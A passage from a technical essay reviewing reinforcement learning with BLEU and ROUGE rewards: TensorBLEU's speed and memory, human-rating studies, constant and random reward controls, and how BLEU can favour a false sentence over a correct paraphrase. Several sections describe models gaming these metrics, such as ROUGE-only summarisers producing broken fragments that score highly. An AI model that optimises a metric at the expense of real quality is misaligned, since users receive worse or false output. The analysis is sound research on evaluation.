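| on the | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| is on | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the first output's five pairs match, giving the same 3/5 as the hand calculation in the first section. The second output contains "the cat" twice but gets credit for it only once, so its precision is 4/5.

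The program repeats this for single tokens, triples and 4-grams. It then computes the precisions, the brevity penalty and the final score for the whole batch at once, with a choice of three smoothing methods. Scoring every output separately takes hardly any longer than computing one pooled score, because both require extracting the n-grams and building the dictionary, which take up most of the time.

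### Token-ID BLEU

TensorBLEU computes Token-ID BLEU, which compares token IDs directly and so saves the time needed to turn them back into text. The scores are good enough for comparing one model's outputs with each other, but not for published results.

Within a single training run, Token-ID BLEU can still score an output differently from ordinary BLEU. Suppose the reference is "the feud is over" and the model writes "the fight is over". Both have four words, so ordinary BLEU applies no brevity penalty. But if the tokeniser splits "feud" into two tokens and keeps "fight" whole, the reference has five tokens and the output has four, so Token-ID BLEU applies a brevity penalty of exp(1 − 5/4), or about 0.78.

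Words that split into several tokens also count for more, because they add their own pairs and triples as well as extra single tokens. Tokenisers tend to split rare words, so the score gives extra weight to names and technical terms. That may be good in translation, but it is a side effect of the tokeniser and wasn't designed to measure quality.

Filipek checked that TensorBLEU and NLTK give the same scores, to within a millionth, for the same lists of token IDs. This shows that TensorBLEU calculates the scores correctly, but the paper reports no training run to test whether a model trained on Token-ID BLEU does as well as one trained on ordinary BLEU.

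### The benchmark

Filipek timed both programs on two machines. One had a T4, a modest GPU available through Google's Colab service, and the other had an A100, a much faster data-centre GPU. The table shows some of the results, each the mean of five runs.

| GPU | Tokens per output | Outputs | NLTK on the CPU | TensorBLEU on the GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T4 | 256 | 128 | 163 ms | 16 ms | 10.2× |
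| T4 | 256 | 512 | 702 ms | 85 ms | 8.3× |
| T4 | 1,024 | 128 | 482 ms | 36 ms | 13.4× |
| T4 | 1,024 | 256 | 974 ms | 84 ms | 11.6× |
| A100 | 1,024 | 32 | 107 ms | 9 ms | 11.9× |
| A100 | 1,024 | 256 | 764 ms | 19 ms | 40.2× |
| A100 | 1,024 | 512 | 1,525 ms | 41 ms | 37.2× |

Small batches leave much of a GPU idle, so TensorBLEU's advantage grows with batch size at first. It shrinks at the largest sizes, where the last doubling of the batch size more than doubled TensorBLEU's time in all three series.

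The count table may be part of the reason. It has a row for every output and a column for every different n-gram in the batch. Doubling the batch doubles the rows and can also double the columns, so the table can become four times as large. Filipek describes the memory use as proportional to the number of different n-grams in the batch, which is true of the dictionary but not of the count table.

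In the worst case, no n-gram occurs twice. An output of 1,024 tokens has 1,021 4-grams, so 256 outputs with one equally long reference each have 522,752 distinct 4-grams. The table of output counts then has 256 × 522,752, or about 134 million, entries. At 8 bytes each, they take up 1.07 gigabytes, and 99.8% of them are zero. The reference counts need a table of the same size. With 512 outputs, each table would take up 4.3 gigabytes on a GPU that may also have to hold the model.

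Real batches need less memory, because common phrases recur and the outputs for one prompt usually share a reference. Users can also save memory by splitting the batch. Eight groups of 32 outputs would need about 17 megabytes per table in the worst case. At 9 milliseconds per group on the A100, the eight groups would take about 72 milliseconds, which is slower than 19 milliseconds but still ten times faster than NLTK.

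### A slow baseline

The 40-fold speed-up is measured against an NLTK loop that handles one output at a time, although the A100 machine had 14 virtual CPU cores. Splitting the outputs among 14 copies of the loop could at best cut the time from 764 milliseconds to about 55.

Filipek calls sacreBLEU more efficient but didn't time it, citing the need to turn tokens back into text as another potential bottleneck. Chang and colleagues timed sacreBLEU, two reward models, and the BLEU function from Hugging Face, a company whose software many researchers use to train models. They scored a single example 100 times with each. The last column of the table multiplies their average times by 40,000, the number of outputs in one of their main training runs.

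| Scorer | One output | 40,000 outputs, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| sacreBLEU | 0.8 ms | 32 seconds |
| Hugging Face BLEU | 4.8 ms | 3.2 minutes |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 39.3 ms | 26 minutes |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 73.2 ms | 49 minutes |

At this speed sacreBLEU would score 256 outputs in about 0.2 seconds. That is roughly a quarter of NLTK's time and ten times TensorBLEU's, though the machines differed and the outputs probably did too. The comparison also slightly understates the reward models' speed, because they can score many outputs in one pass.

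Chang and colleagues used the Hugging Face function to compute BLEU during training, but they recommend the faster sacreBLEU for future work. Even with the slower function, BLEU scoring took only about 3 minutes in a run of 1,250 steps. All their training experiments, including those without BLEU, took 1,357 GPU-hours in total.

Newer CPU programs are faster still. One of them, bleuscore, is written in Rust and can replace Hugging Face's function without other code changes. CodSpeed, which tracks software speed, lists bleuscore's times as about 0.04 milliseconds for a single-sentence test and 0.42 milliseconds for a long-text test. At the slower rate, scoring 256 outputs would take about 0.11 seconds, though the test texts may be shorter than 1,024 tokens.

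### Was scoring a major barrier?

Filipek writes that the overhead of computing BLEU on the CPU "has remained a major barrier" to its wider use as a reward. His benchmark covers only the scoring, so it can't show how much time a training run would save.

Replacing NLTK with TensorBLEU for 256 outputs of 1,024 tokens saves 0.745 seconds per step on the A100 machine. That would make a 30-second step 2.5% shorter and a 2-second step 37% shorter. But only a very small model could finish a step in 2 seconds, because it would have only about 1.2 seconds for everything except scoring, and would need about 1,024 passes in that time just to write the outputs.

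Measured training steps are usually much longer. The first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* averaged 65 seconds per step for the smaller model, with 128 outputs in each step. Its reward was a set of automatic checks, which took about 11 seconds in total over all 150 steps, or about 0.1% of the 2.7-hour run. NLTK's BLEU, at 3 milliseconds per output, would have taken about a minute in total, or 0.6% of the run. In *T2SPO*, which trained models to shop on a simulated website, collecting the rewards took 0.56 seconds of a 380-second step.

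Gholipour and colleagues warn that scoring time isn't always negligible. Some rewards require running code against tests or having another language model judge each output, which can delay the whole training step. BLEU takes far less computation than either.

A training program can also avoid most of the delay from scoring by starting before all the outputs are ready. In the Llama example from *EfficientRollout*, 99% of the outputs finished more than 90 seconds before the last one. A CPU could score all of those while the GPUs generated the rest, so only the last few scores would delay the update.

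Researchers had also been training on BLEU for a decade without a GPU version. RL4LMs, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning, offered BLEU and sacreBLEU as rewards years before TensorBLEU appeared. Filipek released TensorBLEU in his own framework, RxLM, and planned to integrate it with RL4LMs and with TRL, Hugging Face's library for the same purpose. He also suggested using the same counting method for ROUGE.

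TensorBLEU is therefore most useful for small models with fast steps, like those that prompted Filipek to write it, and for rewards that need several BLEU scores per output. Chang and colleagues say BLEU rewards weren't more popular because researchers considered n-gram matching unreliable and easy to game, and because earlier attempts to train on it had led to unstable training and worse text. This is a more plausible explanation than slow scoring.

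## Did training on BLEU or ROUGE produce better text?

Training on BLEU or ROUGE usually raised the score used as the reward. Whether the text improved is less clear, because some experiments had no human ratings and the others had mixed results. Raters preferred translations from BLEU-trained models in one small test but saw no difference in a larger one at Google. In summarisation, raters found the output of models trained only on ROUGE much harder to read.

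### Higher scores and no raters

In 2015 Ranzato and colleagues tested MIXER, their method of switching gradually from supervised training to REINFORCE, on translation, summarisation and photo captioning. The translation data was about 153,000 pairs of German and English sentences from TED talk subtitles. In the summarisation task, the model read the first sentence of a news article and wrote its headline. The reward was BLEU for translations and captions. For headlines it was ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's word pairs that appear in the output.

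| Task | Metric | Supervised training | Some of the model's own words as input | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Headlines | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER had the best score on every task. In translation, though, the earlier remedy for exposure bias (fourth column) gained 2.4 points without using a reward, compared with MIXER's 3.0.

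Nobody rated the outputs, and the samples in the paper are mixed. One article reported that a Jewish human rights group was offering a reward for information about suspected Nazis. The supervised model's headline ended "to reward for war during world war", while MIXER's began "jewish human rights group to offer reward". Another article reported a warning that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical measures. MIXER's headline began "greece does not take radical measures", which states the condition as a fact.

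Ranzato and colleagues also scored the headline models on the metric they had not been trained on.

| Headline model | BLEU | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 8.16 | 13.01 |
| MIXER, rewarded with BLEU | 9.32 | 15.1 |
| MIXER, rewarded with ROUGE-2 | 5.80 | 16.22 |

The model in the last row scores 25% higher than the supervised model on ROUGE-2 but 29% lower on BLEU.

The two metrics can disagree this much because they penalise different faults. ROUGE-2 in this experiment measured only recall, so extra words did not lower the score. Take the reference "the cat sat on the mat" again. The output "the cat sat on the rug by the mat" contains all five of its word pairs and gets a perfect ROUGE-2 of 1, but its BLEU is only 0.49. The truncated output "the cat sat on" gets 0.60 from ROUGE-2 and 0.61 from BLEU. Training on ROUGE-2 would therefore favour the padded sentence, while training on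 BLEU would favour the truncated one. Padding would explain the last row of the table, but Ranzato and colleagues did not report how long the headlines were.

The BLEU-trained model is more encouraging because it improved on both metrics, with about two-thirds of the ROUGE-2 gain that came from training on ROUGE-2 directly. This is better evidence of quality than a gain on BLEU alone, but it is still weak because both metrics count matches with the same reference headline.

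### Google's translation experiment

Google's translation team did ask people. Wu and colleagues first trained their models on reference translations until they stopped improving, using 36 million sentence pairs for English–French and 5 million for English–German. They then added a reward, GLEU, which is the smaller of n-gram precision and recall, and maximised

0.017 × (log-probability of the reference) + (expected GLEU)

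The supervised term still influenced training despite its weight of 0.017, because log-probabilities are much larger in magnitude than GLEU scores. If the model gives each token of a 25-token reference a probability of 0.3, the log-probability of the reference is about −30. Multiplying by 0.017 gives about −0.5, which is similar in magnitude to a GLEU score, since GLEU lies between 0 and 1.

Training continued until BLEU stopped rising on a development set, a separate set of sentences used for tuning. The table gives BLEU on the test set. The single-model scores are averages over eight models, and the ensemble combines the predictions of all eight.

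| System | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| English–French, single model | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| English–German, single model | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| English–French, ensemble | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| English–German, ensemble | 26.20 | 26.30 |

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, English–French improved by almost one BLEU point. The single English–German models got slightly worse on the test set, despite gaining about 0.4 points on the development set. The team had used the development set to decide when to stop training, which tends to inflate its scores.

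Two adjustments to Google's beam search produced part of the French gain without any extra training. One was meant to stop the search favouring short translations, and the other penalised translations that skip parts of the source. Reinforcement learning raised development-set BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0 with both adjustments switched off, but only from 31.4 to 32.2 with the best settings for each model, a gain about half as large. Wu and colleagues suggest that the adjustments helped less after reinforcement learning because it had already taught the models to translate the whole sentence.

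For the human evaluation, raters fluent in both languages compared four French translations of each of 500 source sentences side by side. They scored each translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). A 4 meant the translation kept most of the meaning but might have some grammar mistakes. One of the four translations came from an older phrase-based system, which pieced translations together from short stored phrases.

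| Translation | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural ensemble before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural ensemble after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81 points and the average rating fell by 0.02. Wu and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which may have combined:

- 500 examples may be too few.
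- A gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for raters to notice.
- BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it.

The table gives some idea of how large an improvement to expect. Between the phrase-based system and the first neural ensemble, BLEU rose by 3.35 points and the rating by 0.59, or about 0.18 per BLEU point. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU would add about 0.14 to the rating. (The rate may not carry over, because phrase-based and neural systems make different mistakes.)

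Whether 500 examples are enough to detect a difference of 0.14 depends on how much the ratings vary, and Wu and colleagues give no margin of error. If the difference between a sentence's two ratings has a standard deviation of one point, the margin would be about ±0.09, and the true change would probably lie between −0.11 and +0.07. A gain of 0.14 would then be unlikely, but a small gain or a small loss would be consistent with the results. If the standard deviation is two points, even a gain of 0.14 would be consistent with them.

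The experiment found no detectable gain in the ratings, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning made the translations worse, because a fall of 0.02 on a seven-step scale could easily be chance. The ratings also cover only the French ensembles. Nobody rated the single French models before and after reinforcement learning, although their BLEU gain was slightly larger.

Wu and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data because the ratings had made them doubt that it improved anything except BLEU. The step was slow, so this doubt was a good enough reason to skip it, even without evidence of harm.

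The result also shaped how others saw the method. Stahlberg's (2019) survey of the field, *Neural Machine Translation*, cites Google's ratings and adds that reinforcement learning had trouble improving on stronger systems. By then these systems had newer architectures and extra training data from back-translation, in which a model translates ordinary target-language text into the source language to make new sentence pairs.

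### A test in which raters preferred BLEU training

Shen and colleagues got a more favourable result with minimum risk training, which raises the average BLEU of a set of candidate translations. Two evaluators compared English translations of 100 Chinese sentences without knowing which system had produced each one. On average, they judged the BLEU-trained translation better in about 54% of cases, worse in 23% and equally good in 23%. Excluding ties, they preferred the BLEU-trained translation about 70% of the time, which is unlikely to be due to chance even with only 100 sentences.

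This result may differ from Google's for at least two reasons. Shen and colleagues had 2.56 million Chinese–English sentence pairs, far fewer than Google had for French, so their starting model probably had more obvious mistakes to fix. Their method also includes the reference among the candidates, so training keeps pushing the model towards a human translation as well as towards its own better samples.

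*Beyond BLEU* compared supervised training with minimum risk training on two rewards, BLEU and a learned measure of similarity in meaning. Translators rated the outputs for about 200 sentences per language from 0 to 5 on how well they conveyed the information in the reference. The similarity reward led to the highest ratings for every language except Turkish, where its translations were often repetitive. The researchers had excluded sentences for which the two rewards led to identical translations, so the ratings overstate how much the choice of reward matters on average.

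### Training on ROUGE alone

The clearest evidence of harm comes from summarisation. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained models to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles. The training set had 287,113 articles. Articles averaged 632 tokens and summaries 53.

They trained a supervised model further in two ways. One version trained only on ROUGE-L, which rewards words that appear in the same order as in the reference. The baseline for this reward was the score of the summary the model produced by always choosing the most probable next word. The other version combined the ROUGE-L objective, weighted 0.9984, with the supervised objective, weighted 0.0016. As at Google, the small supervised weight partly reflects the different sizes of the two terms.

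Human evaluators then scored summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well the summary captured the important parts of the article. Five people rated each summary without knowing where it came from.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
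| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE-L had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the lowest human ratings. Its readability score was 2.58 points below the supervised model's, a much larger gap than any in Google's experiment. Paulus and colleagues also give no margin of error, but with 500 ratings per model, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

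The most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences at the end. One summary of an article about the Bahrain Grand Prix starts well but ends "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the supervised model's summary and 44.00 for the mixed model's. Changing the reward to ROUGE-2 didn't solve the problem, because those summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

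Adding the supervised objective solved the readability problem but lost about half the ROUGE-1 gain. The mixed model also got slightly better ratings than the supervised one, by about 0.3 points on each scale, though this could be chance. Readable summaries could still be wrong. The mixed model's Grand Prix summary describes Jenson Button as someone's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which garbles the article's comparison between Lewis Hamilton and Nico Rosberg.

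This makes Google's result easier to interpret. Because Wu and colleagues also kept a supervised term, their method was safer than the one that failed here, and their raters never saw what training on GLEU alone would have produced.

### Choosing summaries by ROUGE

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) compared ROUGE with reward models, using Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. Paid labellers made 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries of the same post, and a reward model learned to predict which summary they would prefer.

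To test ROUGE, they didn't train a model on it. They used a simpler procedure called best-of-N:

1. Sample N summaries of a post from a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters.
2. Score all N with ROUGE or a reward model.
3. Keep the one with the highest score.
4. Ask labellers how often they prefer it to the summary by the post's writer.

A larger N means stronger optimisation, because the chosen text must outscore more candidates. Stiennon and colleagues tested values of N up to 2,048. Quality peaked at a smaller N when they chose by ROUGE than when they chose by any of the reward models, and labellers liked ROUGE's best results substantially less than the reward models' best. Past the peak, quality fell much faster with ROUGE than with the reward models.

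ROUGE lost despite an advantage. It scored each candidate against the human-written summary, whereas the reward models saw only the post and the candidate.

Best-of-N can only choose among summaries that the supervised model already writes, so it is a gentler test than reinforcement learning and can't show whether training on ROUGE would have produced fragments like those in the Grand Prix summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar quality at the same average reward, but they used only learned reward models for reinforcement learning, not ROUGE. They also cite earlier work by Böhm and colleagues, who trained news summarisation models on ROUGE and on a learned reward. People preferred the model trained on the learned reward.

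Another part of the study suggests why ROUGE stopped being useful so early. The table shows how often each method, given two summaries from the same model, picked the one a labeller preferred. Random guessing would match the labeller 50% of the time.

| Method | Supervised, 1.3 billion parameters | Supervised, 6.7 billion | Trained on human feedback, 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
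| Larger reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Summary length | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |

Even on the supervised models' summaries, ROUGE predicted the labellers' choices little better than length did. On summaries from the model trained on human feedback, it did no better than guessing. Some decline is natural, since those summaries were harder to tell apart and the labellers agreed with each other less. But the reward model still picked the labeller's choice 62% of the time, so there were differences to detect.

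ROUGE also ranked the models in the wrong order. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Yet in the setting Stiennon and colleagues used for these comparisons, the models trained on human feedback got slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised ones.

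## Do the gains come from the reward?

When BLEU rises after training on BLEU, the model may not have learned from its scores. In 2019, Choshen and colleagues trained a German–English translation model with REINFORCE and a BLEU-based reward, and its test BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, regardless of quality, BLEU rose to 30.72.

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) disputed the conclusion. In their experiments, a constant reward had almost no effect, while BLEU rewards raised scores by up to 6.7 points on a type of text that was new to the model. Both results can be right if training with BLEU rewards helps a model little on data it already knows and much more on new data.

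### How a constant reward changes a model

A constant reward should have no effect on average because its expected gradient is zero, which is also why subtracting a baseline leaves REINFORCE's average step unchanged. But training uses individual samples, and with a reward of 1, each sample raises the probability of whatever the model wrote.

Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the first word. Drawing the first word raises the log-odds by 0.2, and drawing the second lowers them by 0.8. The average step is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, but four steps out of five raise the probability of the word that was already more likely.

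These steps also tend to concentrate the model's probability on fewer tokens. The usual measure is entropy, which is lower when the probability is more concentrated. With a learning rate of 1, the first word's probability becomes 0.83 after the common draw and 0.64 after the rare one. On average, entropy falls from 0.500 to 0.495, even though the average step is zero.

During training, a translation model encounters each context (a source sentence and the words written so far) only a few times. In most contexts, it never samples the unlikely words whose large updates would offset the gains of likely words. The likely words therefore become more probable, and the model samples them even more often.

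Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this committal behaviour. They gave a simple learner two options with rewards of 1 and 0, and set the baseline to −1 so that even the bad option produced a positive update. Between 5% and 22% of runs settled on the bad option, and larger steps made this more common. They used natural policy gradient, which takes much larger steps when it draws an unlikely option. They proved convergence for ordinary policy gradient on the same problem, so the effect may only slow learning there.

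Choshen and colleagues think much of their BLEU gain came from the model concentrating its probability on fewer tokens. Average entropy was 3.45 in a sample of 1,000 contexts before training on the BLEU-based reward and 2.82 in another sample afterwards. Another clue is that the model did not learn when they subtracted a baseline to make the average reward zero. This should have helped if the model was learning from differences in BLEU, but it would remove the steady push towards whatever the model samples.

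Concentration alone can't explain all the gains, though. If a program always picks the most probable token, making that token even more probable doesn't change the translation. Beam search compares whole sentences, so it could pick a different one. But the token rankings did change. After training with either reward, the reference token ranked first more often and second less often. All contexts share the network's parameters, so an update in one context can change the ranking in another, but this doesn't explain why a constant reward would improve the rankings.

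### Can a low-ranked token reach the top?

Choshen and colleagues also ran a simulation to see how much REINFORCE could change a token's probability. They removed the translation task and kept only the last step of the model, which turns a list of 30,715 numbers into token probabilities. The starting numbers came from a real translation model. They named one token the best and gave it a reward of 2. The ten tokens that were most probable at the start got 1, and all others got 0.

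The best token became the most probable one within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. When it started below fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, the estimated length of a typical training run. Minimum risk training gave similar results, though it concentrated probability much less. Training would therefore leave many errors uncorrected, because when the real model's first choice was wrong, the reference token ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

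The simulation made learning easier in some ways, with noise-free rewards and a learning rate of 0.1, about a thousand times the usual one. But it treated every context separately, so nothing learned in one could help in another. It also had no baseline, so high-probability wrong tokens received a reward of 1 each time the model sampled them and kept gaining probability. With a baseline near 1, they would have gained almost nothing, while the best token would still have gained.

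### Training on a new domain

Kiegeland and Kreutzer tested German–English models in two situations. In the first, they trained a model on about 159,000 sentence pairs from TED talks and then applied reinforcement learning to the same data. In the second, they started with a model trained on 3.9 million pairs from WMT15, a general translation dataset, and applied reinforcement learning to the TED talks. They used the reference translations only to compute the reward.

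They drew one output per sentence, or five for minimum risk training, and ran each reinforcement-learning setting three times. They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model draws less probable tokens. The table shows test BLEU and the relative increase in the average probability of the model's top token.

| Training | Same data: BLEU | Same data: top token | New domain: BLEU | New domain: top token |
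|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | – | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward of 1 | 34.13 | +1% | 20.35 | +115% |
| BLEU | 34.24 | +25% | 22.62 | +89% |
| BLEU, temperature 1.2 | 34.15 | +17% | 21.58 | +79% |
| BLEU, rescaled to −0.5 to 0.5 | 34.30 | +24% | 23.50 | +88% |
| BLEU minus a running average | 34.40 | +28% | 24.53 | +95% |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 34.68 | +33% | 27.08 | +104% |
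| Supervised training on references | – | – | 29.38 | +25% |

Concentrating a model's probabilities on the wrong tokens doesn't improve it. In the new domain, the constant reward concentrated them the most, but it brought no gain and lowered the average probability of the reference token by 0.12. The plain BLEU reward raised that average by almost 0.10. Supervised training brought the largest gain with the least concentration.

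Among the models trained on BLEU in the new domain, those with more concentrated probabilities still mostly scored higher, perhaps because a model becomes more confident as it learns. The link was weaker on the familiar data. Temperatures of 0.8, 1 and 1.2 increased the top token's probability by 30%, 25% and 17%, but the scores barely differed when the model picked the most probable token at each step (33.80, 33.84 and 33.88).

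To check whether the new sentences alone could explain the improvement, Kiegeland and Kreutzer trained the model on its own translations of them. This brought no improvement, so the reward did matter. They also found that a higher temperature or a baseline moved more reference tokens out of the lowest ranks, contrary to what the simulation had suggested.

Some of the original critics later found another way to move such tokens. In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) suspected that the vocabulary was too large for a model to try enough tokens. They used minimum risk training on BLEU, mixed with some supervised training. When they cut the target vocabulary from between 17,000 and 31,000 tokens to 1,000, the average gain from this training across four languages rose from 0.3 to 1.2 points. Reference tokens also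 moved up from much lower ranks.

Even after reinforcement learning, the small-vocabulary models scored lower in all four languages than the large-vocabulary models had scored before it. The large-vocabulary models are a counterexample to the concentration account, because their entropy rose slightly, from 0.258 to 0.264 on a normalised scale, while their BLEU improved.

### Why the two studies disagree

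The choice of data probably explains most of the difference in gains from the BLEU reward. Choshen and colleagues used WMT15 for both stages of training, so their model had already been trained on the reference translations. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer reused data in this way, the plain BLEU reward added only 0.12 points. Their new-domain model also had more room to improve, because it was a quarter as wide as the one Choshen and colleagues used and started at about 20 BLEU.

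Different update sizes may explain why a constant reward gained 0.41 points in Choshen and colleagues' study but 0.01 in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's. The data can't explain the difference, since both studies reused their training data. Choshen and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.005, while Kiegeland and Kreutzer used 0.00001 on familiar data, though the rates aren't directly comparable because the first changed during training. On the familiar data, Kiegeland and Kreutzer's constant reward raised the top token's probability by only 1%, so it hardly tested whether concentrating probability improves BLEU. In the new domain they used a rate ten times higher, and the constant reward made the translations worse. This is evidence against the concentration account, but it isn't a repeat of the original experiment.

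The scale of the reward mattered too. Raw BLEU is never negative, so like the constant reward, it reinforces every sample. Kiegeland and Kreutzer tried two ways of allowing negative rewards. Rescaling BLEU added 0.9 points in the new domain, and subtracting a running average added 1.9. It remains unclear why subtracting a baseline stopped learning in the earlier study. Minimum risk training did better still, but it draws five outputs and also compares them with each other, so the extra samples may not explain the whole gain.

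I would read the two studies as answers to different questions.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer showed that a model can learn from a BLEU reward when it still has room to improve. However, Choshen and colleagues showed that a gain of 0.4 BLEU points is not enough evidence that a model learned from the reward. Many published gains are no larger, including the 0.2 to 0.4 points that Wu, Tian and colleagues got from BLEU rewards alone.

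### Random rewards in mathematics

A similar puzzle appeared in 2025 in work on mathematical reasoning. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with GRPO. Instead of checking its answers, they tossed a coin for each one and gave it a reward of 1 or 0. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. (With GRPO, a constant reward would have had no effect.)

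Random rewards mostly failed to improve models from the Llama and OLMo families. Shao and colleagues traced much of the Qwen gain to the model's existing habit of writing Python code, which it could not run. It did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were more often correct. Random rewards raised the share to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

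They attributed the change to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Training therefore favours tokens that were already likely, as in Choshen and colleagues' account, but through a different mechanism.

Later work has challenged both the explanation and the size of the gain:

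- Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. Most of the papers had scored their starting models too low, so better prompts and settings could have produced some of the gains without training.
- The model may have memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, according to figures collected in *Checking the Checkers* (2026). On newly generated arithmetic problems, *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports steady gains only from accurate rewards.
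- Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that accuracy stayed flat under random rewards with two methods that follow the true policy gradient more closely. With GRPO it rose in one run and fell in another.
- Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often improved without it, while entropy rose.

Chen and colleagues also found gains with a stronger Llama model, and argue that random rewards do less damage when most sampled answers are correct. This helps explain why strong models are more stable, but not why they improve. In the paper's formula, random rewards give correct answers no net reinforcement on average, however many there are.

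Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that the starting model matters even when the training samples are the same. They trained two versions of an OLMo model, taken from neighbouring stages of its original training, on identical answers with identical random rewards. The test problems were newly generated, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. When both versions trained on answers written by the earlier one, the later version gained an average of 4.5 points over 16 runs, and the earlier version gained 0.6. The later version's best run went from 13.5% to 80%, so a single run can badly overstate the effect.

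The cause is still unsettled, and mathematics with right-or-wrong answers differs from translation scored by BLEU. But the results show that even a 20-point gain can occur without an informative reward.

### Controls for a BLEU experiment

The most important control is a second training run with the same settings and an uninformative reward. For REINFORCE without a baseline, this reward can be a constant. GRPO needs random rewards, which could come from shuffling the BLEU scores among each prompt's outputs. This would keep the spread of the scores but remove the information. Chang and colleagues included a random-reward control in their work on instruction following, covered in a later section. Shao and colleagues recommend such controls, along with tests on several model families, in a later version of *Spurious Rewards*.

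Researchers should repeat both runs with several random seeds and report the average rather than the best result. They should also tune the learning rate for each reward, since a control run that barely changes the model is weak evidence about whether the gains come from the reward.

The starting model also needs a fair test, with suitable prompts and decoding settings. Sampling from it at lower temperatures would show how much of the gain comes only from putting more probability on outputs that were already likely. Supervised training on the same references would show whether the BLEU reward adds anything beyond imitating them, and training the model on its own outputs would show the effect of seeing the new prompts.

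Finally, the test data should be new to the model, and the evaluation should include human ratings or at least a metric other than BLEU. In *TAT-R1* (2025), adding BLEU to the reward raised Chinese–English BLEU from 22.32 to 25.08 but lowered scores on COMET, a learned metric. An uninformative-reward control can show that a model learned from BLEU, but not that its translations got better.

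## How can BLEU rise while quality does not?

A sentence can share nearly all of its words with the reference and still mean the opposite. If the reference is "the drug is not safe for children", the output "the drug is safe for children" leaves out only one word but is false. The output "this medicine is unsafe for kids" is correct, although it shares only "is" and "for" with the reference.

Each output has six words and the reference has seven, so both have a brevity penalty of exp(1 − 7/6), or about 0.85. The table shows their precisions, with add-one smoothing for n-grams of two or more words.

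| | "the drug is safe for children" | "this medicine is unsafe for kids" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 6/6 | 2/6 |
| Pairs | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Triples | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| Runs of four | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| BLEU | 0.50 | 0.19 |

If these two outputs form a GRPO group, the false sentence gets an advantage of +1 and the true one gets −1, so the update makes the false sentence more likely.

A larger group helps a little. Suppose the model also writes "the drug is not safe for kids", which scores 0.84. The advantages are then +1.24 for this near-copy, −0.03 for the false sentence and −1.21 for the true paraphrase. Training no longer reinforces the false sentence, but it still strongly discourages the paraphrase.

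### What BLEU rewards besides quality

The true sentence scores badly because it paraphrases the reference. With a single reference, a good synonym lowers the score as much as a mistake does, so training should push a model towards the reference translator's preferred words. The penalty clearly follows from how BLEU is calculated, but direct measurements of this shift in trained models are hard to find.

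The closest evidence comes from *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an experiment on languages with little training data. It reports results in chrF++, a score based mainly on matching runs of characters. Training on BLEU raised chrF++ by 1.60 points on average, while training on chrF++ raised it by 2.47. The gap was largest for difficult languages such as Wolof and Central Aymara, where few n-grams matched. This suggests that BLEU gave weak feedback rather than making the translations worse. Training on chrF++ also has an obvious advantage when chrF++ is the test.

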